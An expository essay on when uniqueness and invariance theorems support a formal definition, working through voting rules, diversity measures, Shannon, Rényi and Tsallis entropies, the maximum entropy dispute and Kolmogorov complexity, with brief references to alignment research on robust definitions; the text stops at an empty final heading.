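# Uniqueness Theorems and Invariance Results as Evidence That a Formal Definition Is the Right One

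## What uniqueness and invariance theorems prove, and what is inferred from them

A uniqueness theorem about a definition proves that no other definition meets a short list of requirements. An invariance theorem proves that some arbitrary choice inside a definition, such as which programming language to use, changes the result by no more than a stated bound. Mathematicians and economists have proved such theorems about measures of information, complexity, preference and fair division. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, now look for similar theorems about agents and their goals. Readers often infer something these theorems don't prove, which is that if only one formula meets the requirements, it must be what "information" or "fair share" meant all along.

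### A vague concept and its exact replacement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he judged the new concept by its exactness, its similarity to the old one, its fruitfulness in further theory and its simplicity. He accepted less similarity for the sake of the other three. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower class was more useful in biology. So a definition can differ from the everyday concept even on clear cases and still be good.

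One word sometimes covers two concepts. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold, or that H is more probable than before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel showed that a few individually plausible principles of confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to the fact that some of the principles held for one sense of the word and some for the other.

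### What the theorems state

In this setting, an axiom is a requirement on a definition, stated precisely enough to use in a proof. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) distinguish axioms in logic, which are obviously true, from axioms in voting theory, which are obviously desirable. Technically, any property can serve as an axiom, but whether it is reasonable to require that property has to be argued outside the mathematics.

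A *characterization theorem* proves that exactly one definition, up to stated choices, meets a list of axioms. This requires both existence and uniqueness, and either can fail without the other. Suppose two voters each name x or y, and a rule turns their ballots into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. With four possible pairs of ballots and three results for each, there are 81 possible rules. Anonymity (swapping the voters changes nothing) leaves 27. Adding neutrality (swapping the names of the options swaps the result) leaves three: majority rule, a rule that elects the other option when the vote is unanimous, and a rule that always declares a tie. Only majority rule also satisfies positive responsiveness, which requires that if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, it wins outright.

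If the designer replaces responsiveness with a requirement that there always be a single winner, no rule satisfies all the axioms. Suppose x wins when Ann votes x and Bob votes y. If the two then trade ballots, neutrality requires y to win and anonymity requires x to win. Results showing that no definition meets the axioms are called impossibility theorems. The same setting has therefore allowed three rules, one rule or none, depending on which reasonable-sounding axiom was added last.

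Most characterization theorems prove that something is unique only "up to" certain differences, which are left open. The standard example is temperature on scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit (F = 1.8C + 32). Any claim that depends on either choice is an artefact of the scale. For example, 20°C may seem twice as hot as 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit these rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

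The differences a theorem leaves undecided are harmless for thermometers, but in other cases they can be most of the question. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, compares two communities of birds. A has four species, but most of its birds belong to one of them, while B has three species in equal numbers. People who value every species will call A more diverse, while people who care about balance will choose B. Ecologists measure diversity with a family of measures called the Hill numbers, D_q, in which a higher q gives less weight to rare species. Suppose the shares in A are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent. Then D_0 is 4 for A and 3 for B, while D_∞, which is one divided by the largest share, is about 1.2 for A and 3 for B. Leinster proves that the Hill numbers are the only diversity measures with certain natural properties, but this theorem, though strong, leaves open which community is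 more diverse. Leinster holds that no value of q is right or wrong, and that scientists pick different values for different purposes.

An *invariance theorem* takes a definition that involves an arbitrary choice and bounds how much the result can change with that choice. Whether the choice matters depends on how large the bound is relative to the quantity being measured. If two rulers never disagree by more than two millimetres, either will do for measuring a table, but the choice between them can matter a great deal when measuring an ant.

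A *representation theorem* proves that anything obeying certain axioms can be described by a certain kind of mathematical object. For example, suppose a person's preferences among finitely many options are complete (the person can compare any two) and transitive (if they prefer a to b and b to c, they also prefer a to c). Then a utility function can assign each option a number so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. Conversely, any preferences described by such a function are complete and transitive. For choices without risk, the numbers are unique only up to increasing transformations, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 describe the same preferences. Under the further axioms of expected utility, which cover gambles, only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

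Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, stress that such a theorem is only an equivalence. If 78 per cent of the people in a data set choose in line with the axioms, then the same 78 per cent choose as if they maximized utility. Restating a theory as axioms therefore cannot improve its fit, but it can change how believable the theory looks. Few people will accept that they maximize a function, while many will accept that their preferences are not circular. For this reason the paper calls axioms rhetorical devices, meaning honest tools of persuasion.

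### The inference, and the hope behind it

The inference from theorem to concept rests on two premises, that the concept satisfies certain axioms and that only one definition satisfies them. It concludes that this definition is the right one for the concept. The theorem proves only the second premise. The inference also assumes that the right definition was among the candidates. A theorem about single-number measures can rule out all but one of them even when the concept needs a whole curve of numbers, as diversity seems to.

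Carnap would have objected to the conclusion that a formal definition is the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought an explication of a concept could be better or worse for a purpose, but not correct. Some alignment researchers have a practical reason for wanting more than that.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy stops being a good one once people optimize for it. In the essay's stock example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for weight and got lumps of steel. Powerful AI systems would optimize much harder than a nail factory, so Wentworth looks for what he calls true names, formulations of a concept that keep working as intended under heavy optimization pressure.

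He argues that such things exist by giving an example from security engineering. A designer worries that a device leaks secrets by radio, and arranges for the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still recover information from higher-order statistics. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is exactly zero, yet a leak of 0 reveals that the secret is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another, is about 0.92 bits in this example. If the designer instead makes the mutual information zero, the two signals are statistically independent, so no analysis of the leak beats guessing without it.

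Readers of the essay raised two objections to this example. One was that nobody can confirm *zero* mutual information from a finite sample. Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems come from bad generalization, not from approximation, because if a proxy stays within ε of the true goal everywhere, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε. The nail count was close to the goal in ordinary factories but far from it in the ones that the planners created. The other objection is more serious. Suppose the key is a random bit, the power draw is another, and the radio emits 1 exactly when the two differ. Neither the radio nor the power draw alone reveals anything about the key, but an adversary who records both can work it out. This doesn't count against mutual information as the measure, because the key does share information with the *pair* of observations. A designer who checked only the radio would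 have correctly proved that the radio alone reveals nothing about the key, but not that the two signals together reveal nothing.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to prove, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In a reply to a reader, he gave force as an example. The stretch of a spring is one way to measure force, and the notion can be trusted to hold up elsewhere because force relates very reliably to mass and acceleration. Uniqueness is not part of this test. In the radio example, too, the support for mutual information comes from a guarantee about what adversaries can learn, not from uniqueness.

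Some commenters in the same discussion doubted the whole idea. One asked what the true name of a crab or a ghost would be, and added that a clean formal concept may exist without being the one anyone cares about. Another thought that robustness results from having the right formulation and can't be what makes it right, much as "hard to push" doesn't define inertia. Wentworth largely agreed, but suggested that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. In several replies, commenters defended the idea by arguing that most concepts, including heat and motion, look messy until someone finds the clean version.

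Steven Byrnes's current guess, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), is that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction) have no true names, or none that would help with alignment. Byrnes argues that people tell manipulation from honest advice by asking whose free will an action ultimately came from, and that they picture free will as having no upstream causes. Nothing in the world matches that picture, since every desire has causes. If that guess is right, a uniqueness theorem for manipulation, empowerment or corrigibility would single out a formula that corresponds to no underlying concept.

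### What mathematicians count as a natural definition

Mathematicians have long experience of telling good definitions from contrived ones. A central case in Jamie Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* is the Legendre symbol, which looks contrived. For an odd prime p and a whole number n, it equals 0 if p divides n, 1 if n otherwise leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 if it does not. It seems to exist so that the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem with several cases, can be stated in one line. But the symbol has properties one would not expect of a contrived definition. The symbol of a product, for instance, is the product of the symbols: for p = 7, both 3 and 5 get −1, and 15, which leaves remainder 1, gets 1. After nearly two centuries of work on more general laws, the Legendre symbol turned out to be a special case of a much broader function,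 the Artin symbol. Tappenden concludes that the Legendre symbol is natural, and that nobody could have told this from the form of its definition.

Prime numbers bear more directly on uniqueness. Schoolchildren learn that a number above 1 is prime if only 1 and itself divide it. Another definition calls a number prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two definitions give the same set of primes among the whole numbers above 1, so no theorem about *which* of these numbers are prime could be evidence for one definition over the other. The definitions differ for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and 2 divides the second product without dividing either factor, even though 2 has no proper factors. Algebraic number theorists gave the word "prime" to the definition about products because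 the important explanations turned out to depend on it.

Tappenden holds that fruitfulness and explanatory power distinguish a natural concept, whose boundaries come more from the subject matter than from the person defining it. The philosopher David Corfield also finds that mathematicians work with something close to the "natural kinds" of the sciences, and he asks whether these kinds depend on human interests.

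### When a theorem is evidence

A theorem is evidence for a definition only if we would be more likely to find such a theorem for the right definition than for a wrong one. If people choose the axioms before they have a formula in mind, and only one candidate satisfies them, a wrong definition is unlikely to be that candidate. But if someone starts with a favourite formula and looks for axioms that only it satisfies, they will always succeed. At worst, they can take "the measure equals this formula" as an axiom and, with patience, split it into four or five conditions that look innocent. The theorem is then no evidence for the definition, because someone could have proved it whether the definition was right or wrong.

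Endriss and Schmidtlein report that Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, reminds authors that the properties they think important should drive a study, not the wish for a neat characterization of one mechanism. Endriss and Schmidtlein also suggest measuring the strength of an axiom by the share of conceivable rules that violate it (two thirds for anonymity in the election above). They count a result as more surprising when individually weak axioms combine to produce it. An axiom that excludes nearly every rule by itself more or less determines the result.

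Gilboa and colleagues illustrate how restricting an axiom can make readers suspicious. The independence axiom for gambles requires that someone who prefers P to Q also prefers a mixture of P with R to the same mixture of Q with R. Restricting the axiom to gambles whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars would make it logically weaker, and hence safer, but readers would trust it less because they would assume that the author had tried the general version and failed. They would be more willing to accept a restriction to gambles without very small probabilities, because experiments show that people handle small probabilities badly.

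The same paper describes a case in which an axiom gave a good reason to prefer one definition to another. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, covered only very simple gambles, and economists wanted to extend it. One proposal was to multiply the value of each prize by a weight depending on its probability. Suppose a 10 per cent chance gets weight 0.15 and certainty gets weight 1. Ten different prizes from 90 to 99 dollars, each with a 10 per cent chance, then have a total value of about 142, which beats a sure 100 dollars even though every prize is smaller. The principle that rules this out, that a gamble is worse if all its prizes are worse, was already widely accepted and did not have to be invented for the purpose. It counted in favour of a rival extension, which Tversky and Kahneman adopted in 1992.

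Dates alone do not settle the matter. Someone may find an axiom late that a person ignorant of the formula would have accepted at once. The order of discovery is a clue to whether the formula shaped the axioms, and often the only clue available. For any particular theorem, four questions get at most of what matters:

1. **Were the axioms defensible before anyone knew the formula?** If their only attraction is that they lead to it, the theorem adds nothing.
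2. **Does the remaining freedom matter at the sizes people use?** A free choice of unit rarely does. A free parameter that reverses the verdict does, and so does an error bound larger than the quantity itself.
3. **Does a small change of axioms change the answer?** In the two-voter election one substitution took the number of surviving rules from one to zero.
4. **Is there independent support?** This means a result showing that the definition does useful work which its axioms did not mention, such as the guarantee against eavesdroppers that comes with zero mutual information.

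## Shannon entropy and the axioms that single it out

Entropy, in information theory, measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome when they know only the probabilities. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and mathematicians have been proving uniqueness theorems about it ever since. For outcomes with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the entropy is

H(p_1, …, p_n) = p_1 log(1/p_1) + … + p_n log(1/p_n).

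Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. Shannon's example has three outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The values of log(1/p) are 1, 1.585 and 2.585, so H = 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431, or about 1.46 bits.

The same number results from making the choice in two stages. The first stage is a fair coin toss between the first outcome and the other two, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the result is the other two, the second stage chooses between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The second stage happens only half the time, so the total is 1 + 0.918/2, again about 1.46 bits. The *chain rule* requires this agreement for every way of splitting a choice into stages: the uncertainty of the whole is the uncertainty of the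 first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second, weighted by the probability of each branch.

### The axioms and the proof

Shannon asked for continuity, for a measure that grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and for the chain rule. He proved that only multiples of H meet all three. Révész and Révész, in *Properties of Entropy*, give a later and better-known version by Aleksandr Khinchin, which has four axioms:

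- **Continuity.** A small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the measure.
- **Maximum.** For a given number of outcomes, the measure is largest when all of them are equally likely.
- **Impossible events.** Adding an outcome of probability zero changes nothing.
- **Chain rule.** As above.

The first three axioms are hard to dispute, but they exclude very little. For instance, one minus the largest probability satisfies all three, even though its formula looks nothing like H. The chain rule excludes nearly all the other candidates, so it is the axiom to be suspicious of.

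The proof starts with L(n), the measure of n equally likely outcomes. Choosing one of six outcomes is the same as choosing one of two groups of three and then one member of that group, so the chain rule gives L(6) = L(2) + L(3), and in general L(mn) = L(m) + L(n). L also never decreases, because adding an impossible outcome to n equally likely ones leaves the measure at L(n), which can't exceed L(n + 1), the maximum for n + 1 outcomes.

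If a function L turns products into sums and never decreases, it must be a multiple of the logarithm. Comparing powers of 2 and 3 shows why. Since 3^12 (531,441) lies between 2^19 and 2^20, 12 L(3) lies between 19 L(2) and 20 L(2), so L(3)/L(2) is between 1.583 and 1.667. Higher powers narrow this range around 1.585, the base-2 logarithm of 3.

Grouping then extends the result to rational probabilities. Put six equally likely outcomes into groups of three, two and one, so that the groups have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. By the chain rule,

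log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + (1/2) log 3 + (1/3) log 2 + (1/6) log 1,

which leaves 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333, or 1.46 bits, for the entropy of the groups. Any list of rational probabilities has a common denominator, so the same trick works for all of them, and continuity takes care of the irrational ones. Nothing remains free except a constant multiple, which is a choice of unit. With natural logarithms the same three outcomes have an entropy of 1.01 "nats" instead of 1.46 bits, and every comparison between two entropies comes out as before.

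Dmitry Faddeev reached the same conclusion in 1956 from fewer axioms. He assumed continuity, symmetry (reordering the outcomes changes nothing) and the chain rule for the simplest case, in which one outcome splits into two. Leinster (2017), in *Functional Equations II*, notes that the full chain rule makes the symmetry assumption unnecessary. He says this bothered him because he could hardly imagine a measure of uncertainty without symmetry.

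Jäckle and Keller (2017), in *Tsallis Entropy and Generalized Shannon Additivity*, show where the symmetry comes from. Take a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, halve each part, and list the four pieces in two orders:

1. p/2, p/2, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2
2. p/2, (1 − p)/2, p/2, (1 − p)/2

Grouping the first two pieces and the last two gives H(p, 1 − p) + H(1/2, 1/2) for either list. Grouping only the middle two gives H(p/2, 1/2, (1 − p)/2) plus a remainder, which is half of H(p, 1 − p) for list 1 and half of H(1 − p, p) for list 2. The two lists have the same total, so their remainders must be equal, which means H(p, 1 − p) = H(1 − p, p). The chain rule therefore already implies this symmetry. A short set of axioms may assume as much as a long one, so the number of axioms is a poor guide to how surprising a uniqueness theorem is.

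### Entropy as lost information

In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) ask how much information a process loses when it merges outcomes, rather than how much uncertainty a distribution has. If a clerk learns which of Shannon's three outcomes occurred but reports only whether it was the first, the report carries 1 bit of the original 1.46, so the clerk has lost 0.46 bits.

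"A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss" imposes three conditions on a measure of information loss. When one process follows another, their losses must add. When a coin with probability λ decides which of two processes to run, the loss must be λ times the first loss plus 1 − λ times the second. The loss must also be continuous. Only multiples of the drop in Shannon entropy satisfy all three conditions.

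Nothing in these conditions suggests a logarithm, so they do well on the first of the four questions from the previous section, whether the axioms were defensible before anyone knew the formula. But the result is not really independent evidence, because its proof derives the chain rule from the conditions and then applies Faddeev's theorem. The new version adds a better reason for the weights in the chain rule, which now look like those in an ordinary average over a coin toss. The entropy depends on these weights. In the version of the theorem for measures whose total need not be 1, Baez and colleagues require that scaling a process by λ scales its loss by λ. Replacing this factor with λ^α, for some fixed α other than 1, gives a different entropy.

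### Shannon's justification, and the coding theorem

Shannon attached little importance to his uniqueness theorem. He wrote that the theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory", and that he gave them mainly to make some later definitions plausible. He thought the definitions would have to be justified by their implications.

The main implication is the source coding theorem, which proves that long messages from a source can be compressed to about H bits per symbol, and no further. Suppose a source emits a, b and c independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A message of 1,000 symbols will almost certainly contain about 500 a's, 333 b's and 167 c's, and each such message has a probability of roughly 2^−1459. Together these typical messages have a probability close to 1, so there are roughly 2^1459 of them, out of about 2^1585 possible messages. Sender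 and receiver can number the typical messages in advance and transmit only the number, which takes about 1,459 bits. If they allow only 1,300 bits, they can number just 2^1300 messages, and the actual message will almost certainly not be among them.

Shannon's precise statement also shows that it makes no difference to this argument, in the long run, whether "almost certainly" means 90 per cent or 99.99. If we count messages of a given length, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches some level q between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the count divided by the length tends to H as the length grows, whatever q is.

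Codes for short messages also come close to the entropy. The code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11 uses an average of 1.5 bits per letter, against an entropy of 1.46, and codes for longer blocks of letters bring the average closer to the entropy. Shannon also estimated that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant, counting structure that spans up to about eight letters. He got similar figures by several methods, including deleting letters from a text and seeing whether people could restore them.

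Physicists had already arrived at the same formula by counting. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, derives it from the number of ways to arrange a system, which Ludwig Boltzmann had used to define the entropy of a gas. For example, six letters, three of them a, two b and one c, have 60 arrangements, and log₂ 60 divided by 6 is 0.98 bits per letter. With 600 letters in the same proportions, the result is 1.44 bits per letter, and as the number of letters grows it approaches 1.46, the Shannon entropy of those proportions.

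The coding theorem and the counting argument support entropy independently of the axioms, none of which mentions codes or arrangements. This is the kind of support that the fourth question is about. It is also much better evidence than the uniqueness theorem, because someone who doubts that uncertainty must obey the chain rule can still check that a file won't compress below its entropy. Mutual information, the measure in the leaking radio example, is a difference of such entropies, so it has the same support. But the coding theorem concerns long messages, where chance variations average out, and the counting argument assumes that particles fall independently into a fixed set of states. Other measures may be appropriate where these conditions don't hold.

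### Rényi and Tsallis: other chain rules, other entropies

In 1961 Alfréd Rényi proposed a family of entropies with a parameter q, which can be any positive number except 1:

R_q = log(p_1^q + … + p_n^q) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, the Rényi entropy R_q approaches Shannon entropy. Like Shannon entropy, it is additive for independent variables, so two dice have twice the entropy of one. But it fails the chain rule. For Shannon's three outcomes, R_2 is 1.36 bits, while the two-stage calculation gives 1 + 0.848/2, or 1.42. Korbel explains that Rényi entropy does obey a modified chain rule, which uses a different kind of average over the branches, with different weights. In this example, the second stage contributes 0.36 bits under the modified rule instead of 0.42, which gives the correct total of 1.36.

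The ecologists' Hill numbers are 2 raised to the power of the Rényi entropies (in bits). In the earlier comparison of two bird communities, the choice of q therefore determines which is more uncertain as well as which is more diverse. Requiring Shannon's chain rule fixes q at 1, which settles the ranking.

Constantino Tsallis brought a second family into physics in 1988, although information theorists had studied nearly the same formula two decades earlier:

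S_q = (1 − p_1^q − … − p_n^q) / (q − 1).

Suyari's *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem* replaces the second-stage weight p in Khinchin's chain rule with p^q. It proves that, for each q, only Tsallis entropy satisfies the modified axioms, up to a constant factor. The proof follows Khinchin's step by step, first for equally likely outcomes, then for rational probabilities, and then for all probabilities by continuity.

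With q = 2, Tsallis entropy is the probability that two independent draws differ. For Shannon's three outcomes, this is 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36), or 0.611. The chain rule gives the same value by splitting the draws into two stages. The draws differ at the first stage with probability 1/2. They both land in the second branch with probability 1/4, and then differ there with probability 4/9, which brings the total to 1/2 + 1/9. The weight is p² because both draws must land in the same branch. Anyone interested in whether two draws differ would write down this rule without having heard of Tsallis, so the p² weight need not be an axiom worked out backwards from the formula.

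The uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy can need fewer assumptions than the one for Shannon entropy. Jäckle and Keller prove that for values of q other than 1 and 2, the modified chain rule is enough by itself, without assuming continuity. The ordinary chain rule needs another assumption, though it is enough to require that the measure be bounded for choices between two outcomes. If needing fewer assumptions were a sign of the right concept, it would favor Tsallis entropy over Shannon entropy. A small change in the wording of the axioms can also undo the uniqueness. Jizba and Korbel (2017), in *On the Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-Additive Entropies*, show that a chain rule of Tsallis's type allows several entropies until someone specifies how to average the uncertainty that remains after the first stage.

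Physicists want such alternatives because they usually expect entropy to grow in proportion to the size of a system. Shannon entropy does this if the number of possible states grows exponentially, as it does for independent coins. But if a strongly constrained system of size n has only n² equally likely states, its Shannon entropy is 2 log n, which grows much more slowly than n, while its Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 is 2(n − 1). Physicists can rarely tell from the data which entropy to use, though. Tsallis entropy is popular for systems in which extreme values are common, because maximizing it can produce heavy-tailed distributions. But as Korbel points out, maximizing Shannon entropy under a different constraint can produce the same distributions.

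### A password with 51 bits of entropy

Suppose a careless user picks one well-known password with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from 2^100 others. By the chain rule, the Shannon entropy of this choice is 1 + 100/2, or 51 bits. A careful user who picks uniformly at random from 2^51 passwords makes a choice with the same entropy. An attacker's first guess has a one in two chance of success against the careless user and about a one in two quadrillion chance against the careful one.

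*Min-entropy*, the limit of Rényi entropy as q goes to infinity, distinguishes them. It equals log(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely outcome, so it measures how likely the best single guess is to succeed.

| Measure | Careless user | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the number of possible passwords (q = 0) | 100 bits | 51 bits |
| Shannon entropy (q = 1) | 51 bits | 51 bits |
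| Rényi entropy with q = 2 | 2 bits | 51 bits |
| Min-entropy (q → ∞) | 1 bit | 51 bits |

The average number of guesses is no better a guide than Shannon entropy. For the careless user it is about 2^98, because half the time the attacker has to search an enormous list.

Shannon entropy gives the right answer for storage. By the coding theorem, a company that wants to store a very long list of passwords chosen in the careless way will need about 51 bits for each. But the chain rule, the axiom that gives the uniqueness theorem its strength, is wrong for measuring how hard a password is to guess. It adds 50 bits because the user chooses well in the half of cases in which the attacker has already failed. Someone who had asked beforehand what a measure of *guessability* should satisfy would have had no reason to accept the chain rule.

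"Uncertainty" covers more than one concept, much as "confirmation" did for Carnap, and the other concepts have theorems too. In *An Intrinsic Characterization of Shannon's and Rényi's Entropy*, Schlather and Ditscheid (2024) characterize Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy and min-entropy by a shared list of conditions plus a final condition that differs for each. A reader cannot tell from the theorems alone which of the three to use for passwords.

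### The dispute over maximum entropy

One could try to avoid the chain rule altogether by asking what entropy is *for*. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with partial information, such as the average of a quantity, should adopt the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson set out to derive this principle from the consistency of inference alone, with no appeal to measures of information. They required in particular that:

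- the method give a single answer;
- the answer not depend on how one labels the states or chooses coordinates;
- it not matter whether one treats separate subsets of states separately or together;
- it not matter whether one treats independent systems separately or together.

Shore and Johnson concluded that maximizing any function other than entropy would lead to inconsistency, unless that function always had its maximum in the same place as entropy. Their result looks like stronger evidence than Khinchin's theorem, since it reaches the same formula from an unrelated starting point.

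The proof soon needed repair. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"* (1983), Johnson and Shore pointed out that for discrete outcomes their axioms did not imply the more general form of the principle, which starts from a prior distribution. They added an axiom that the prior estimate should not change if new information is consistent with it.

The more damaging objection came from the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink, whose *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997) argues that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that maximizing any Rényi entropy also meets the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, prove a version of this. The permitted functions are again the Hill numbers, (p_1^q + … + p_n^q)^(1/(1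 − q)) for any q above 0, along with any function that ranks distributions in the same order.

The key requirement concerns independent systems. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent in each of two towns. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives a 49 per cent chance of rain in both, 9 per cent in neither and 21 per cent in each town alone, as if the towns were independent. Maximizing the Rényi entropy with q = 2 gives 45, 5 and 25 per cent. Both answers keep the chance of rain in each town at 70 per cent, so both pass if the requirement is only that treating the towns jointly or separately gives the same chance for each town. But under the second answer, learning that it rained in the first town lowers the chance in the other to 64 per cent (45/70), even though the forecaster had no evidence of a link between them.

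In 2013 the physicist Steve Pressé and colleagues made this complaint in general form, arguing that entropies other than Shannon's introduce biases that the data do not support. They took the requirement to mean that the joint distribution must be a product. According to Korbel's review, Tsallis answered in 2015 that this interpretation is unsuitable for strongly correlated systems, and Pressé's group then defended it.

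Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to the original proof. Shore and Johnson assumed that when the constraints on two systems are unrelated, the joint distribution must be a product. Their axiom as worded does not require this, because having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. Adding the product requirement as an explicit axiom of "strong system independence" leaves only Shannon entropy.

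They also give a case in which the usual method seems to go wrong. Two quantum particles are entangled when no mixture of independent states can produce their correlations. If the only data are the average b of a certain joint measurement, then for b between about 0.41 and 0.5 the state that maximizes Shannon entropy is entangled, although an unentangled state fits the data equally well. With q of 2 or more, the method gives an unentangled state. The example counts against the usual method only for someone who already holds that one should never infer entanglement when an unentangled state fits the data, a further requirement that Shore and Johnson did not impose.

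The critics seem to be right that the axioms as stated do not imply Shannon entropy, but that doesn't mean forecasters should change their methods. Someone who knows only the two separate chances of rain would need a reason to prefer 45 per cent to 49, and Uffink's theorem doesn't provide one.

The dispute continued in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018), where Oikonomou and Bagci argued that Rényi entropy does violate the axioms. Jizba and Korbel replied in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) that there is no violation when the accounting is done properly. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), they showed that Khinchin's axioms yield Uffink's whole family if they are loosened by changing the chain rule. The two sets of axioms then lead to the same family, but they do not fix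 q.

*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends that practitioners consider Uffink's wider family where strong correlations make strong system independence implausible. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, defends the logarithmic formula as the only tool that meets certain design criteria, including that it should apply to every problem and use prior information. Requiring one formula for every problem is a substantial demand, because Uffink's family would allow a different q for each kind of system.

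Two recent papers try to single out Shannon entropy by adding another axiom. One of them, *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), requires an inference method to give the same answer to equivalent statements of the same problem. For example, someone estimating how many people are in each part of a building should not revise the figure for the upper floors after learning only about the ground floor. If the information concerns whole floors, mentioning rooms in the description should not change the floor totals either. Requirements like these leave a broad class of methods, each of which minimizes some measure of distance from a prior. To narrow the class to the method that corresponds to Shannon entropy, the paper adds two more independence requirements, the last of which excludes the Rényi family.

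Somazzi and Garlaschelli, in *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025), add a different axiom to Uffink's family, which is that nobody should be able to infer the parameter q from a completely uniform distribution. Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom because its value for n equally likely outcomes is log n whatever q is, whereas the value of Tsallis entropy changes with q. This result is compatible with that of Trésor and colleagues, since Shannon entropy is the Rényi entropy with q = 1. But Trésor and colleagues' last axiom fixes q at 1 for every problem, while Somazzi and Garlaschelli's leaves it to be learned from data. In the forecaster's case, a different q would give an answer other than 49 per cent.

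## Kolmogorov complexity and its independence from the programming language

Shannon entropy applies to a source that could have produced many different messages, so it has no obvious value for a single object. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. He doubted that it was reasonable to imagine a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each, and proposed instead to measure the novel's information by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

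By this measure a million zeros are simple, because one line of code prints them. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly complex, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

To make this exact, let a machine U be a computable function that takes a program p (a string of bits) and either prints a string U(p) or runs forever. One can think of U as the interpreter for a programming language. The complexity of a string x on this machine is

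C_U(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The trouble is the subscript. The shortest program for *War and Peace* in one language won't have the same length as the shortest in another, and nothing in the definition favours either.

### The invariance theorem

The solution relies on *universal* machines, which can imitate every other machine. One can be built by numbering all the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is possible because each has a finite description. The universal machine U counts the zeros before the first 1 in its input and uses the count to pick a machine. For example, four zeros and a 1 select machine 5, which then runs on the rest of the input, so the program p for machine 5 becomes 00001p for U. In the same way, every machine V has a fixed string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every p.

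The proof is now short. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then vp prints x on U, so

C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|.

The string v depends on V but not on x. In programming terms, it is an interpreter for V's language written in U's. If V is also universal, then some string u lets V simulate U, and C_V(x) ≤ C_U(x) + |u|. So for every x, the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer prefix, u or v.

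Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, had already published essentially this result, and called the prefix "translation instructions". He wanted to predict how sequences continue, and gave a higher prior probability to sequences with shorter programs. Almost nobody noticed his work until Kolmogorov cited him, according to Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* The two men reached the definition from different problems, one about prediction and one about information, which counts a little in its favour.

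### How large is the constant?

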